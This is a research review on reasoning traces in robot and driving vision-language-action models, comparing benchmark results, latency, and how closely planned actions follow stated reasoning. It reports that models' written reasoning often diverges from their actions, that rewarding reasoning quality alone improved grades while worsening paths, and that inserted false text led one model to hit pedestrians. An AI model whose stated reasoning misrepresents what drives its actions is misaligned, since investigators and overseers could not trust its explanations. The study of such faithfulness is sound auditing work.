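High-level reasoning helped only when paired with a description of the movement. This fits poorly with the closed-ramp example, where the valuable part of the reasoning is working out what the sign means. A description of the next movement is already close to the action the policy has to produce, so writing it could help the policy without improving its understanding of the scene.

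Pretraining this policy on trace data from one labelled dataset raised most scores slightly, but using four datasets lowered scores by 2.2 to 3.6 points across VLABench's five sets of tasks. The team blames errors in the automatic labels, such as boxes that jump between nearly identical frames, and the fact that every later token is generated from text that may already contain a mistake. A policy that writes down the frying pan's position as the pot's will probably describe and then carry out a movement towards the frying pan.

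ERVLA avoids this problem by generating no text when it acts, and it uses an action expert instead of action tokens. It was tested on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, alongside a version with the same action training but no reasoning labels.

| Change to the scene | No reasoning labels | ERVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 68.6% | 77.2% | 71.7% |
| Robot starting pose | 43.2% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
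| Sensor noise | 76.4% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Object layout | 68.8% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Light | 82.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Wording | 72.6% | 87.1% | 85.9% |
| Background | 72.6% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| All | 70.8% | 86.9% | 85.5% |

ERVLA doesn't write out any reasoning at run time, so deliberation before acting can't explain the 16-point gain from the labels. The largest gain, 32 points, came when the arm started in an unusual pose. Knowledge from the web isn't relevant to that change. Predicting the gripper's position and path most likely taught the network to adjust its movements to the arm's current position.

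The effect of the reasoning labels also depends on the rest of the training. ERVLA's VLM learns to propose several candidate movements and estimate how good each one is. Removing that component lowered the overall score to 61.9%, below the score without the reasoning labels. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained partly on labelled subtasks, came within 1.4 points of ERVLA overall and did better under four of the seven changes.

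LIBERO-Plus changes only things that shouldn't affect the task, so VLABench is the better test of reasoning about meaning. On VLABench, the labels raised the average success rate from 40.9% to 53.2%, but the gain was 17 points on familiar tasks and only 5 on tasks that require common sense. On the common-sense tasks, ERVLA scored 44.0%, almost the same as π0.5 at 43.9%. If the labels mainly helped the model apply general knowledge, the gain would probably have been larger on the common-sense tasks than on the familiar ones.

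On physical robots, ERVLA and π0.5 scored about the same in simple scenes (96% and 97%). When the instruction referred to an object indirectly, for example as the one that isn't a fruit, ERVLA scored 42% and π0.5 scored 31%. That comparison used five trials of each of five tasks, so the 11-point difference could easily be chance.

The team also compared policies built on nine VLMs. Without traces, VLMs that scored better on general tests didn't reliably make better policies, as Kim and colleagues also found in RoboAlign. With traces, the stronger VLMs made better policies more consistently. This is some evidence that traces help a policy use its VLM's abilities to choose actions, even if the knowledge it uses is more about space and movement than about common sense.

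### Thinking at run time

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* tests run-time deliberation directly by comparing the same model with its thinking switched on and off. The Google DeepMind team gave physical robots multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, and alternated between the two versions on the same robot so that neither had easier conditions. They gave credit for partial completion and report a sizable improvement with thinking on. Both versions have the same weights, so training data and model size can't explain the improvement.

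The team's explanation is that thinking splits a hard translation into two easier ones. The VLM first uses its skill with images and language to turn "sort the clothes" into something like "move the gripper to the left, closer to the clothes". Turning that sentence into motor commands is much simpler. If this is right, thinking should help most when the instruction is least specific about the next movement.

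The comparison has two limitations. First, a long task isn't necessarily a new one, and a policy may need written thoughts only to keep track of which clothes it has already sorted. Second, a model that has learned to act on its own thoughts may do badly without them simply because it was trained with them. ERVLA, by contrast, was trained to act without a reasoning trace.

In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning policy, GTA-VLA, in deliberately new conditions. The policy writes out the subtasks, the positions of the relevant objects, and a rough path for the gripper. For the test, they built SimplerEnv-Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera, lighting, starting state, wording and objects of the SimplerEnv simulator. GTA-VLA succeeded in 61.4% of trials, compared with 52.3% for X-VLA, the best of the other policies tested, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

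GTA-VLA's lead was largest with unseen objects (58.3% against 36.2%) and smallest with reworded instructions (68.1% against 66.3%). It was already ahead in the original scenes (81.2% against 76.0%), so only about four points of the nine-point lead seem specific to the new conditions. The two policies also use different VLMs and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning labels added to GTA-VLA's roughly 306,000 training recordings.

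Removing parts of the trace gives a cleaner comparison, though the team did this only in the original scenes. The success rate dropped from 81.2% to 66.7% without the object positions, to 68.8% without the subtasks and to 78.1% without the gripper's path. The VLABench results, in which the path helped most and the boxes did harm, may differ because that experiment added one kind of content to an empty trace, while this one removed one kind from a full trace. Object positions may be useless to a policy on their own but still valuable as part of a plan.

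Replacing the three fixed parts with free-form text lowered the success rate to 65.6%, well below X-VLA's score without any text. This suggests that a poorly organised reasoning trace may lead to worse results than having no trace.

GTA-VLA also accepts hints from a person, who can mark the target in the image. In a harder test with unseen toys, fruit and tools, the policy succeeded in 27.8% of trials with a detailed instruction and in 56.9% with a box around the right object. The team generated the boxes from the simulator's own data, so they were perfectly placed, whereas a hurried user might place them less accurately. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that many failures came from reasoning about the wrong object. The policy could often make the required movement once it had the right target.

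### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

Driving has no natural supply of reasoning traces, because human drivers don't write down why they brake. Many existing datasets include explanations written afterwards, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* identifies three common faults in them. Some are vague, such as advice to be cautious, some mention facts that don't affect the decision, such as sunny weather, and some cite events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. A model trained on explanations that cite later events learns to give reasons it couldn't have seen.

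The team designed its chain-of-causation labels to avoid these faults. Suppose a driver steers around traffic cones. The labelling process picks a moment about half a second before the driver reacts. The annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes what might matter, such as the cones and a car in the next lane. They then watch the following six seconds and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. The written trace may include only causes from the first two seconds.

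NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments this way. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the labels, and VLMs such as GPT-5 produced the rest. In a quality check, the new labels scored 133% higher for causal reasoning than free-form text. GPT-5 graded the check and might have favoured its own style, although it agreed with human graders 92% of the time.

Training has three stages and starts from Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers to develop common sense about the physical world. In the first stage, the model learns to produce paths, each consisting of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures that cover 6.4 seconds. As in Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation, the VLM learns to predict these numbers as tokens, a separate trajectory decoder learns to produce them as continuous values, and the decoder's errors don't change the VLM.

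The decoder turns noise into a path by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers mix the human driver's value a with a random value ε:

x = t · a + (1 − t) · ε,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the driver's value). The decoder receives x, t and the VLM's internal activations, and learns to predict the difference a − ε, which is the direction to move in. Suppose that the right acceleration is −2 m/s² and the random starting value is 0.5. The difference is −2.5. In five equal steps, the decoder adds −0.5 each time and passes through 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5 to reach −2. In practice, it adjusts all 128 values at once, and its predictions of the direction are only approximate. Because the reasoning trace is part of the input, a trace that mentions braking can shift the whole path towards braking.

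In the second stage, supervised training on the labelled segments, the model learns to write the trace and then the path by imitating the examples. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several traces and paths for the same scene, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is higher when a second AI model judges that the trace matches the reference, when the path agrees with the trace, and when the path is smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

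At this stage, rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised its average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but also raised the average error of the planned path from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. Judging a model by its text can therefore be misleading. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path reduced the error to 1.92 metres. With all the rewards in place, the share of close encounters with other road users was 3.7%, down from 6.9% before reinforcement learning.

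### What reasoning adds to driving

To measure what reasoning adds, the NVIDIA team trained another copy of the model on the same segments, but with paths only. On a set of difficult scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.994 metres from the human driver's path for this copy and 0.868 metres for Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA reports this as an improvement of up to 12%. On ordinary scenes, the improvement was 4.8% with the same model size and route information. The second premise predicts this larger gain on harder scenes.

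A third copy generated only short labels for the manoeuvre, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and scored 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes. About half the gain therefore came from naming the manoeuvre, and the rest came with the causal explanation.

In closed-loop simulation, the path-only model left the road in 17% of scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 11%, which NVIDIA reports as a 35% reduction. Close encounters fell by 25%, from 4% to 3%. The test used 75 scenes, so the path-only model left the road in about 13 and had a close encounter in 3, compared with about 8 and 2 for Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA gives error margins of two or three percentage points on each rate. The reduction in departures from the road is probably real, but the reduction in close encounters could easily be due to chance. When the team counted only the close encounters for which the car was to blame, the average distance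 between incidents was almost identical for the two models, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

The simulated traffic also replayed recorded movements, so it couldn't react to the car. NVIDIA tested the model in a real vehicle, which drove through city traffic without human intervention, but that test didn't include a path-only model for comparison.

The test scenes came from different regions than the training data, so the streets were new to the model, but the training data did include rare examples of the same kinds of event. NVIDIA's training recordings cover 80,000 hours, and the company chose segments to label that involved the kinds of decision difficult scenes require, such as passing a construction site or yielding to a pedestrian. The results therefore show that reasoning helps when examples are sparse, but they are weaker evidence that it helps when there are none.

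*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits reasoning and driving between two models. A VLM takes an image of the road and writes a short reasoning trace about nearby vehicles and signs, followed by an instruction such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn". A driving VLA receives the image and the instruction, but not the trace, and plans the path. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA had a driving score 4.77 points higher than SimLingo, the best earlier model. On 11 scenarios that the team classed as long-tail, including accidents and blocked junctions, the gap was 8.04 points.

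The larger gain in rare scenarios again fits the premise, but an ablation shows that most of the overall gain came from splitting the system into two models rather than from written reasoning. With the same training labels as SimLingo, the split raised the score from SimLingo's 85.94 to 88.81. Adding reasoning traces and more detailed instructions raised it to 90.71. The split accounts for 2.87 of the 4.77 points gained, but it also doubled the number of VLMs, from one billion-parameter model to two. The traces and detailed instructions together account for the remaining 1.90 points.

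Bench2Drive's construction sites and accidents are also among CARLA's usual scenarios. Fail2Drive's scenes are not, and SimLingo's score fell by 23% on them. Like SteerVLA, SimLingo writes out its intended manoeuvre before driving, and SteerVLA uses SimLingo's recordings and much of its design. SteerVLA's success with rare but familiar types of scene may therefore not extend to unfamiliar obstacles such as a deer or a row of hay bales.

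### Noisy images and new surroundings

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested whether reasoning before acting helps a policy cope with poor images. They added heavy random grain to the camera images in LIBERO and ran 600 trials per model in each condition.

| Model | Reasoning | Parameters | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 7 billion | 96.5% | 89.0% |
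| DeepThinkVLA | Written text | 3 billion | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| RD-VLA | Latent, 12 passes | 0.5 billion | 89.2% | 14.8% |

The difference between written reasoning and no reasoning was too small to rule out chance. RD-VLA, the model with latent reasoning, almost stopped working. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to its looping design, partly because OpenVLA-OFT comes from the same family of VLMs but behaves very differently. Their explanation is plausible, but RD-VLA also has one-fourteenth as many parameters and a different action decoder, so comparing three models isn't enough to establish the cause.

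The team then switched off DeepThinkVLA's text under the same noise. Its success rate changed by 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and a further analysis put the true effect within five points in either direction. The change was this small even though the model hadn't been trained to act without text, which probably put the text-free version at a disadvantage. Writing out text therefore doesn't seem to be what protects DeepThinkVLA from noise.

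Image noise gives a model very little to reason about, so this test measures robustness more than understanding. Noise in the motor commands is an even clearer test of robustness, because it enters after the reasoning step. When the team added strong noise there instead of to the images, the success rates of all three models fell below 10%.

Latent reasoning has also failed under a more natural change. Zhang and colleagues trained LaST₀, an earlier latent model, on a physical two-armed robot. Its success rate fell from 60.8% in the surroundings it had trained in to 6.7% when those surroundings changed. In simulation, after the background changed, LaST₀'s internal state reflected the right task in only 2% of observations.

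Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to what LaST₀'s vectors have to predict. Each one must match the appearance of a whole future camera image, which is mostly table and wall, so the network learns what the laboratory looks like. Their own model also predicts the area around the object and its destination. It succeeded in 90.8% of trials in familiar surroundings and 37.5% in changed ones, which is far better than LaST₀ but still a loss of more than half its successes. The improvement was less clear in simulation, where the new model scored higher than LaST₀ under both familiar conditions (55.2% against 37.5%) and new ones (30.2% against 22.4%), but lost a slightly larger share of its score when conditions changed.

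These failures show that extra computation before acting can make a policy more dependent on its training conditions if the training rewards it for predicting the wrong things, but they are not enough to reject latent reasoning in general.

### Deliberation, training or extra resources

To separate the possible causes, a team would need to compare three versions of the same model: one trained without reasoning traces, one trained on traces but not writing them in use, and one trained on traces and writing them in use. The difference in performance between the first two would measure the value of training on traces, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of writing them before acting.

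The strongest evidence is for using reasoning as a training signal. ERVLA, trained with reasoning labels but producing no reasoning text when acting, scored 16 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than a version trained without those labels. The Toyota study also supports this, since written descriptions of a robot's movements improved its policies in changed conditions. The evidence on reasoning before acting is mixed. Gemini Robotics 1.5 did better on long tasks with thinking turned on, while DeepThinkVLA did about as well without its reasoning text on short tasks with noisy images. Both results could be right, because written reasoning may help a robot keep track of its place in a long task but make no difference in a short one, such as putting a can in a basket.

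Alpamayo-R1's main comparison can't show whether any benefit comes from training on reasoning traces or from writing one before acting, because the path-only model did neither. Removing the trace from an already trained model tests the effect of writing it more directly, and researchers have since done this with later Alpamayo models.

Extra resources explain part of the gains in some studies. SteerVLA has an additional VLM, and GTA-VLA has different training data from its rival. NVIDIA controlled for both by training models of the same size on the same segments, but even its comparison has a less obvious source of extra data, because GPT-5 wrote most of Alpamayo-R1's labels. Similarly, Qwen3.5-397B, a VLM with about a hundred times as many parameters as ERVLA's, wrote the plans and reasons in ERVLA's labels. A small model trained on such text may acquire the larger model's knowledge of the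 scenes, which could improve its driving or grasping whether or not it learns to reason. Researchers could test this by training a model on the same information in the form of answers to separate questions, instead of a text that leads to an action.

NVIDIA used simple rules to derive its short manoeuvre labels from the car's recorded motion, without a larger model. These labels brought half the gain in difficult scenes, so knowledge borrowed from a larger model can't explain the whole gain, though it might explain the other half.

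On this evidence, training on reasoning traces makes policies more robust, which supports the second premise's claim that reasoning can be useful. The premise also includes the stronger claim that a model can work out the right response to something missing from its driving or robot data. To test this, researchers would take two versions of one model, one that writes out its reasoning before acting and one that acts without writing, and show both a sign or a request whose meaning appears only in web data. They would then count how often each version responds correctly. GTA-VLA's results with unseen objects come closest to this test, but they don't include the version that acts without writing.

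### The cost in delay

Whether the text is necessary at run time matters because generating it takes time. On an NVIDIA workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to get from image to path, while the path-only model takes 29. The extra 70 milliseconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about two metres, are spent generating a 40-token trace. The total is just within the 100-millisecond limit that NVIDIA treats as typical for real-time driving, so there is little room for a longer explanation. At the same generation rate, a 400-token trace would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 20 metres.

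NVIDIA's system has time to generate a reasoning trace only because its trajectory decoder is fast. The decoder uses flow matching to produce a path in under 9 milliseconds, while writing the path as tokens would take 222 milliseconds and bring the total latency to 312 milliseconds.

SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds per decision, and its simulator pauses during that time, so its gains in long-tail situations have been shown only with traffic stopped while it computes. On a real street, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres before responding to what it had seen. Gao and colleagues haven't yet tried to make the system faster, but they expect standard techniques to help.

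GTA-VLA deals with delay by running its two parts at different speeds. The VLM updates its reasoning occasionally, while a small action decoder combines the latest reasoning with fresh camera images, so the arm can react quickly to a small slip. But if a change in the situation requires a new plan, the decoder has to follow the old one until the VLM catches up. This may delay a robot clearing a table by a second or two, but a car often needs a new plan when it has the least time to wait for one.

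A model could also save time by reasoning only when a scene is ambiguous or dangerous, which NVIDIA lists as future work. It would need a way to recognise such scenes before reasoning about them.

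## Whether actions follow the stated reasoning

The argument's third premise is that the actions follow the reasoning. If they don't, the 70 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 takes to generate its reasoning trace are wasted. In the freeway example, if the model writes that the ramp is closed, it must also plan a path that stays on the freeway.

The largest direct test is *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). The team collected rare driving scenarios and compared what ten models wrote about them with the paths those models planned.

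### A thousand rare scenarios

The KITScenes LongTail dataset contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from two years of driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They include road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, heavy rain, night driving, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Some are ordinary junctions where the car could reasonably go several ways and must follow its instruction. Each scenario has video from six cameras and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". A model receives the car's past movement, the instruction and camera images, and plans the next five seconds. The results below are for the 400 test scenarios.

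Wagner and colleagues give each plan a multi-maneuver score from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference paths, because more than one manoeuvre can be acceptable. A plan like the expert driver's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable path that does not follow the instruction scores 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. Plans in the top three categories lose up to two points if they are jerky or winding. A plan that only partly resembles its closest reference scores proportionally less, so one with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references scores 3.5, minus any deduction for jerkiness or winding.

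This test is open-loop, so the team checked how well the multi-maneuver score tracks closed-loop performance by having SimLingo drive simulated Bench2Drive routes. The correlation was 0.59, which means the multi-maneuver score accounts for about 35% of the variance in closed-loop scores. Distance from the expert's path, with a correlation of −0.45, accounts for about 20%. The check covers only one model in one simulator.

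### How to measure coherence

To measure reasoning-action coherence, Wagner and colleagues compare the text with the path on four actions per scenario, one for speed and one for steering in the first three seconds and another pair for the last two. A small language model turns the relevant phrase in the text into a vector and picks the standard command with the most similar vector, so "slow down a little" becomes "decelerate slightly". The team classifies the path's actions using fixed thresholds. At speeds up to 60 km/h, an average deceleration between 0.6 and 2.5 m/s² counts as slight, and so does a sideways movement between 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

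Suppose a car is travelling at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) towards a construction site that blocks the right side of its lane. The model's written plan is to slow down slightly and steer slightly left, then maintain speed and steer straight.

| Action | Stated in the trace | Planned path | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, first 3 seconds | Decelerate slightly | Slows from 11 to 8 m/s, or 1 m/s² | Yes |
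| Steering, first 3 seconds | Steer slightly left | Moves 0.3 m left, which counts as straight | No |
| Speed, last 2 seconds | Maintain speed | Stays at 8 m/s | Yes |
| Steering, last 2 seconds | Steer straight | Goes straight | Yes |

Three of the four actions match, so the coherence is 0.75 and the scenario isn't fully coherent. The missing 20 centimetres would be trivial on an open road, but here the car could fail to clear the barrier because of them.

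Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match. If each action independently matched 77% of the time, all four would match in only 0.77⁴ ≈ 35% of scenarios.

The classifier's errors in reading the text probably explain little of the disagreement. In a test with synonyms and paraphrases, its average score was 0.95 out of 1 over three languages and 0.99 in English. The steering labels are a more serious concern because they depend on how far the path ends from the line straight ahead of the car, so a car that follows its lane round a bend counts as steering. A model that correctly wrote "keep lane" might then appear incoherent. The format of the text could also matter, because the general-purpose models had to choose four commands from a list, whereas the Alpamayo models write a single sentence in their own style, which may not cover the last two seconds.

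### Better plans with little coherence

Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with 4.69. UniAD and DMAD, two driving models that don't write out reasoning, scored 3.29 and 3.52. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenarios, but AutoVLA, which reasons in text, scored only 3.13. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the ranking whether reasoning caused the difference.

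Alpamayo 2 scored best, but its median was only 3.5, the score for a plan that resembles none of the reference paths. The scenarios, though rare, may also have appeared in the training data.

The table compares each model's planned path with a path that carries out its stated actions. The last column shows how often the path based on stated actions scored higher, excluding ties.

| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Average coherence | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions | Stated actions better |
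|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 0.59 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 0.77 | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 0.61 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 0.56 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 0.67 | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 0.77 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 0.50 | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 0.73 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
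| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 0.71 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.61 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

The first four models are for driving, the next three are for robots and other physical tasks, and the last three are general-purpose. Full coherence ranged from 3% to 50%, so even the most coherent model departed from at least one stated action in half the scenarios. When the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, full coherence ranged from 21% to 42%.

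More coherent models are not consistently better planners. Alpamayo 2 plans best but is the second least coherent model. Cosmos-Reason2 is the most coherent but plans worse than OneVL, and the scoring method may have raised its coherence score. When it copied the car's past path instead of planning a new one, as it often did, the team substituted a straight path at constant speed, which perfectly matches a trace that describes maintaining speed and steering straight.

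### Carrying out the stated actions

To test whether the text or the planned path was the better guide, Wagner and colleagues turned the stated actions into a smooth path using a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. At low speed, "decelerate slightly" becomes a deceleration of about 1.3 m/s², and "steer slightly left" becomes a target about one metre to the left.

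This raised the scores of eight of the ten models by up to 1.34 points, but lowered the scores of the two Alpamayo models by 0.39 and 0.37. The team concludes that most of the models reason well but turn their reasoning into motion badly, while the Alpamayo models plan better than they reason.

The gains are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the team tuned the bicycle model on expert driving from the same dataset, and the ten models had never trained on that dataset. General-purpose models must also write a path as 25 pairs of coordinates, so they can easily turn a sound decision into a clumsy path. The bicycle model would improve such a path even if the text contained no better decision. Running each planned path's own four actions through the same equations would separate the bicycle model's effect from the effect of any better decision in the text.

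The losses are also ambiguous, because the Alpamayo models might have lost points even if their reasoning had been as good as their planning. When the team reduced the expert driver's path to four coarse commands and ran those through the equations, the result scored only 5.93, so the commands evidently leave out much of what makes a path good.

### Removing or scrambling the trace

Whether a model's actions match its stated reasoning is a separate question from whether they depend on it, so Wagner and colleagues also had the models plan without reasoning. Without it, the score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA, but fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for OneVL. Most of these changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

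They then made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks improbable words. At a temperature of 1.5, the traces were a jumble of word fragments, code and foreign characters. Coherence fell sharply because the text no longer described an action, but the driving scores fell only moderately. The path decoder can still use the VLM's processed camera images and apparently relies mostly on those.

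OneVL's written explanation can't affect its path, because the model computes the path from latent reasoning and a separate decoder produces the explanation afterwards. Removing the latent reasoning lowered the model's score by 0.06 points.

A model trained on reasoning can therefore generalise better than its rivals even if its written reasoning has little effect on its driving. ERVLA's results showed that training on reasoning traces can help a policy that writes none when it acts. For Alpamayo 2, this benefit is still a hypothesis, because no one has compared the model with a version trained without traces.

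*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the report on the Qwen team's driving model, offers a fairer test of removing the reasoning trace, because about three quarters of the examples used to train the model's planner had none. Adding a trace raised the model's score on Waymo's benchmark of rare situations from 7.76 to 7.78 out of 10, and its score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 87.8 to 88.2 out of 100. The developers acknowledge that the planned path doesn't always follow the written rationale. They suspect that part of the small gain comes from the extra internal information that accompanies the text rather than from the text's meaning.

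### Changing what the model wrote

Removing a reasoning trace shows whether the plan gets worse without it, while replacing the trace shows whether the plan shifts towards what the new text says. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) replaced traces in four driving models. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, since any new wording can shift the path slightly.

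Reversing or rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average. Blanking its cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so changing the text's meaning had at most about 19% of that effect. The team calls this weak coupling. But blanking the cameras hides the whole road, while the edit changes only one decision. The edit also moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, which could put a car inside a crosswalk instead of in front of it. The text had a modest effect on this model and a smaller one on the others.

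AutoVLA's path moved by 0.67 metres when the team deleted its reasoning text and by 0.26 metres when they reversed the text's meaning. In the Karlsruhe test, deleting the text left AutoVLA's driving score almost unchanged. These results can both be right, because a path can move by half a metre without becoming better or worse.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning traces match the direction of travel. When Alpamayo 1.5's traces included a plan to go left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. Bends may again distort the Alpamayo figure, since a car that nudges left within a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. AutoVLA's figure may overstate how closely its actions follow its reasoning, because the model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction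 to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn.

The driving model Orion's stated reasoning often matches its actions, but the text apparently affects its driving through something other than its meaning. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested Orion in the CARLA simulator, where its stated and actual speed changes agreed in 74% to 100% of the road sections near a hazard or signal. When they inserted a reasoning trace that had accompanied braking, the model planned to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds. Shuffling the words of that trace into nonsense produced almost the same reduction, 0.43 metres, and replacing it with the single word "depicts", repeated, produced a reduction of 0.85 metres.

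Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently in the same simulator. When the team inserted text about a stopped car while the road was empty, the car the model was driving slowed down and was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The team also tested false text stating that the road was clear. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the model always stopped without this text but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with it. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four trials. The false text had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane.

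These results conflict with those of *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which gave Alpamayo 1.5 rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene and found that the planned paths were nearly identical. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Alpamayo learned from real footage, so CARLA's unfamiliar graphics probably guide it less and the text more. They therefore regard their effect sizes as upper limits. *CausalDriveBench* offers partial support for this explanation, since another model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to the text once its camera images were removed. However, Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to the text in any of the conditions tested there.

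If text matters more when the images are unfamiliar, tests on ordinary footage underestimate its influence in new situations. A trace could then improve or worsen the model's actions, depending on whether it is correct. In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on an empty suburban road because its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It completed the route every time after researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate. Making the same edits on footage that ranges from familiar to strange could test whether the text's influence grows as the images become less familiar.

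There is little comparable evidence for robots. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted DeepThinkVLA's reasoning traces. The robot's actions depended on the object names in the trace, but not on the order of the steps, the spatial terms or whether the text made sense. The trace may mainly identify the target object, which would fit GTA-VLA's large improvement when a person marked the right object.

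### What reinforcement learning changed

NVIDIA reports a more favourable result. It trained Alpamayo-R1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the model's stated reasoning and its path, and says that consistency rose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that NVIDIA hasn't published how it measures this agreement, which makes the result hard to compare with others'.

Two outside results suggest that such training has an effect. In CARLA, inserted text influenced Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as it influenced Alpamayo-R1, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to every kind of change in meaning, while R1 responded strongly to only one. They say the models differ only in that 1.5 received reinforcement learning and the released version of R1 did not. But according to Nguyen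 and colleagues, 1.5 also has a stronger VLM and more training data, either of which could have contributed.

The rise in consistency that NVIDIA measured is compatible with the Karlsruhe result, in which only 16% of scenarios showed full coherence. Consistency may have started low, NVIDIA may have counted coarser actions, and gains from rewards on training scenes may not carry over to rare ones.

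Rewards can also target dependence on the reasoning trace more directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that compares the probability the model assigns to its planned path with and without its trace, and is positive if the trace makes the path more probable. Another version compares the path's probability given the trace with its probability given text that implies a different manoeuvre. Both encourage the model to use its trace when planning, but neither checks whether the trace is true.

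### Decisions that follow the text but not the scene

A model could fully satisfy the third premise and still drive badly if its reasoning isn't tied to what the cameras show. Oh and Lee (2026) studied this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* using counterfactual reasoning, in which a model considers what would have happened if some cause had been absent. They trained five small VLMs on accident videos, each with and without such reasoning, and had them choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed.

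Counterfactual reasoning made the models more cautious. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 46% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 22%, but kept its speed in only 45% of the cases that called for keeping it, down from 59%. In ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%.

The researchers then masked objects in the videos and left the text unchanged. If the model had understood the cause of an accident, hiding that cause should have changed its decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52% of cases when they hid the object that caused the accident, 55% when they hid an irrelevant object and 52% when they hid a patch of background. Human participants changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden.

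A model that is merely more cautious can appear to reason better on a benchmark. In a further experiment on ordinary driving, Oh and Lee looked at samples where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways. A model without counterfactual reasoning planned such a movement in 19% of these samples, while a model with counterfactual reasoning did so in 6%. Because most recorded driving is nearly straight, a model that rarely steers can still have a low average error.

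The reasoning of larger driving models may be better grounded in the images. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove objects that AutoVLA and two Alpamayo models had named in their reasoning, and the new traces no longer mentioned them. But the paths didn't always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed about the same.

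### Using traces to audit a vehicle

After a crash, a car's written reasoning may not show an investigator why it acted as it did. If a car writes that a closed ramp is open and then takes it, the experiments above make it unsafe to conclude that it did so because it misread the sign. The path may have had another cause and might have been the same if the text had been correct. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that some designs produce the text and the path in parallel from the same visual features, so neither explains the other.

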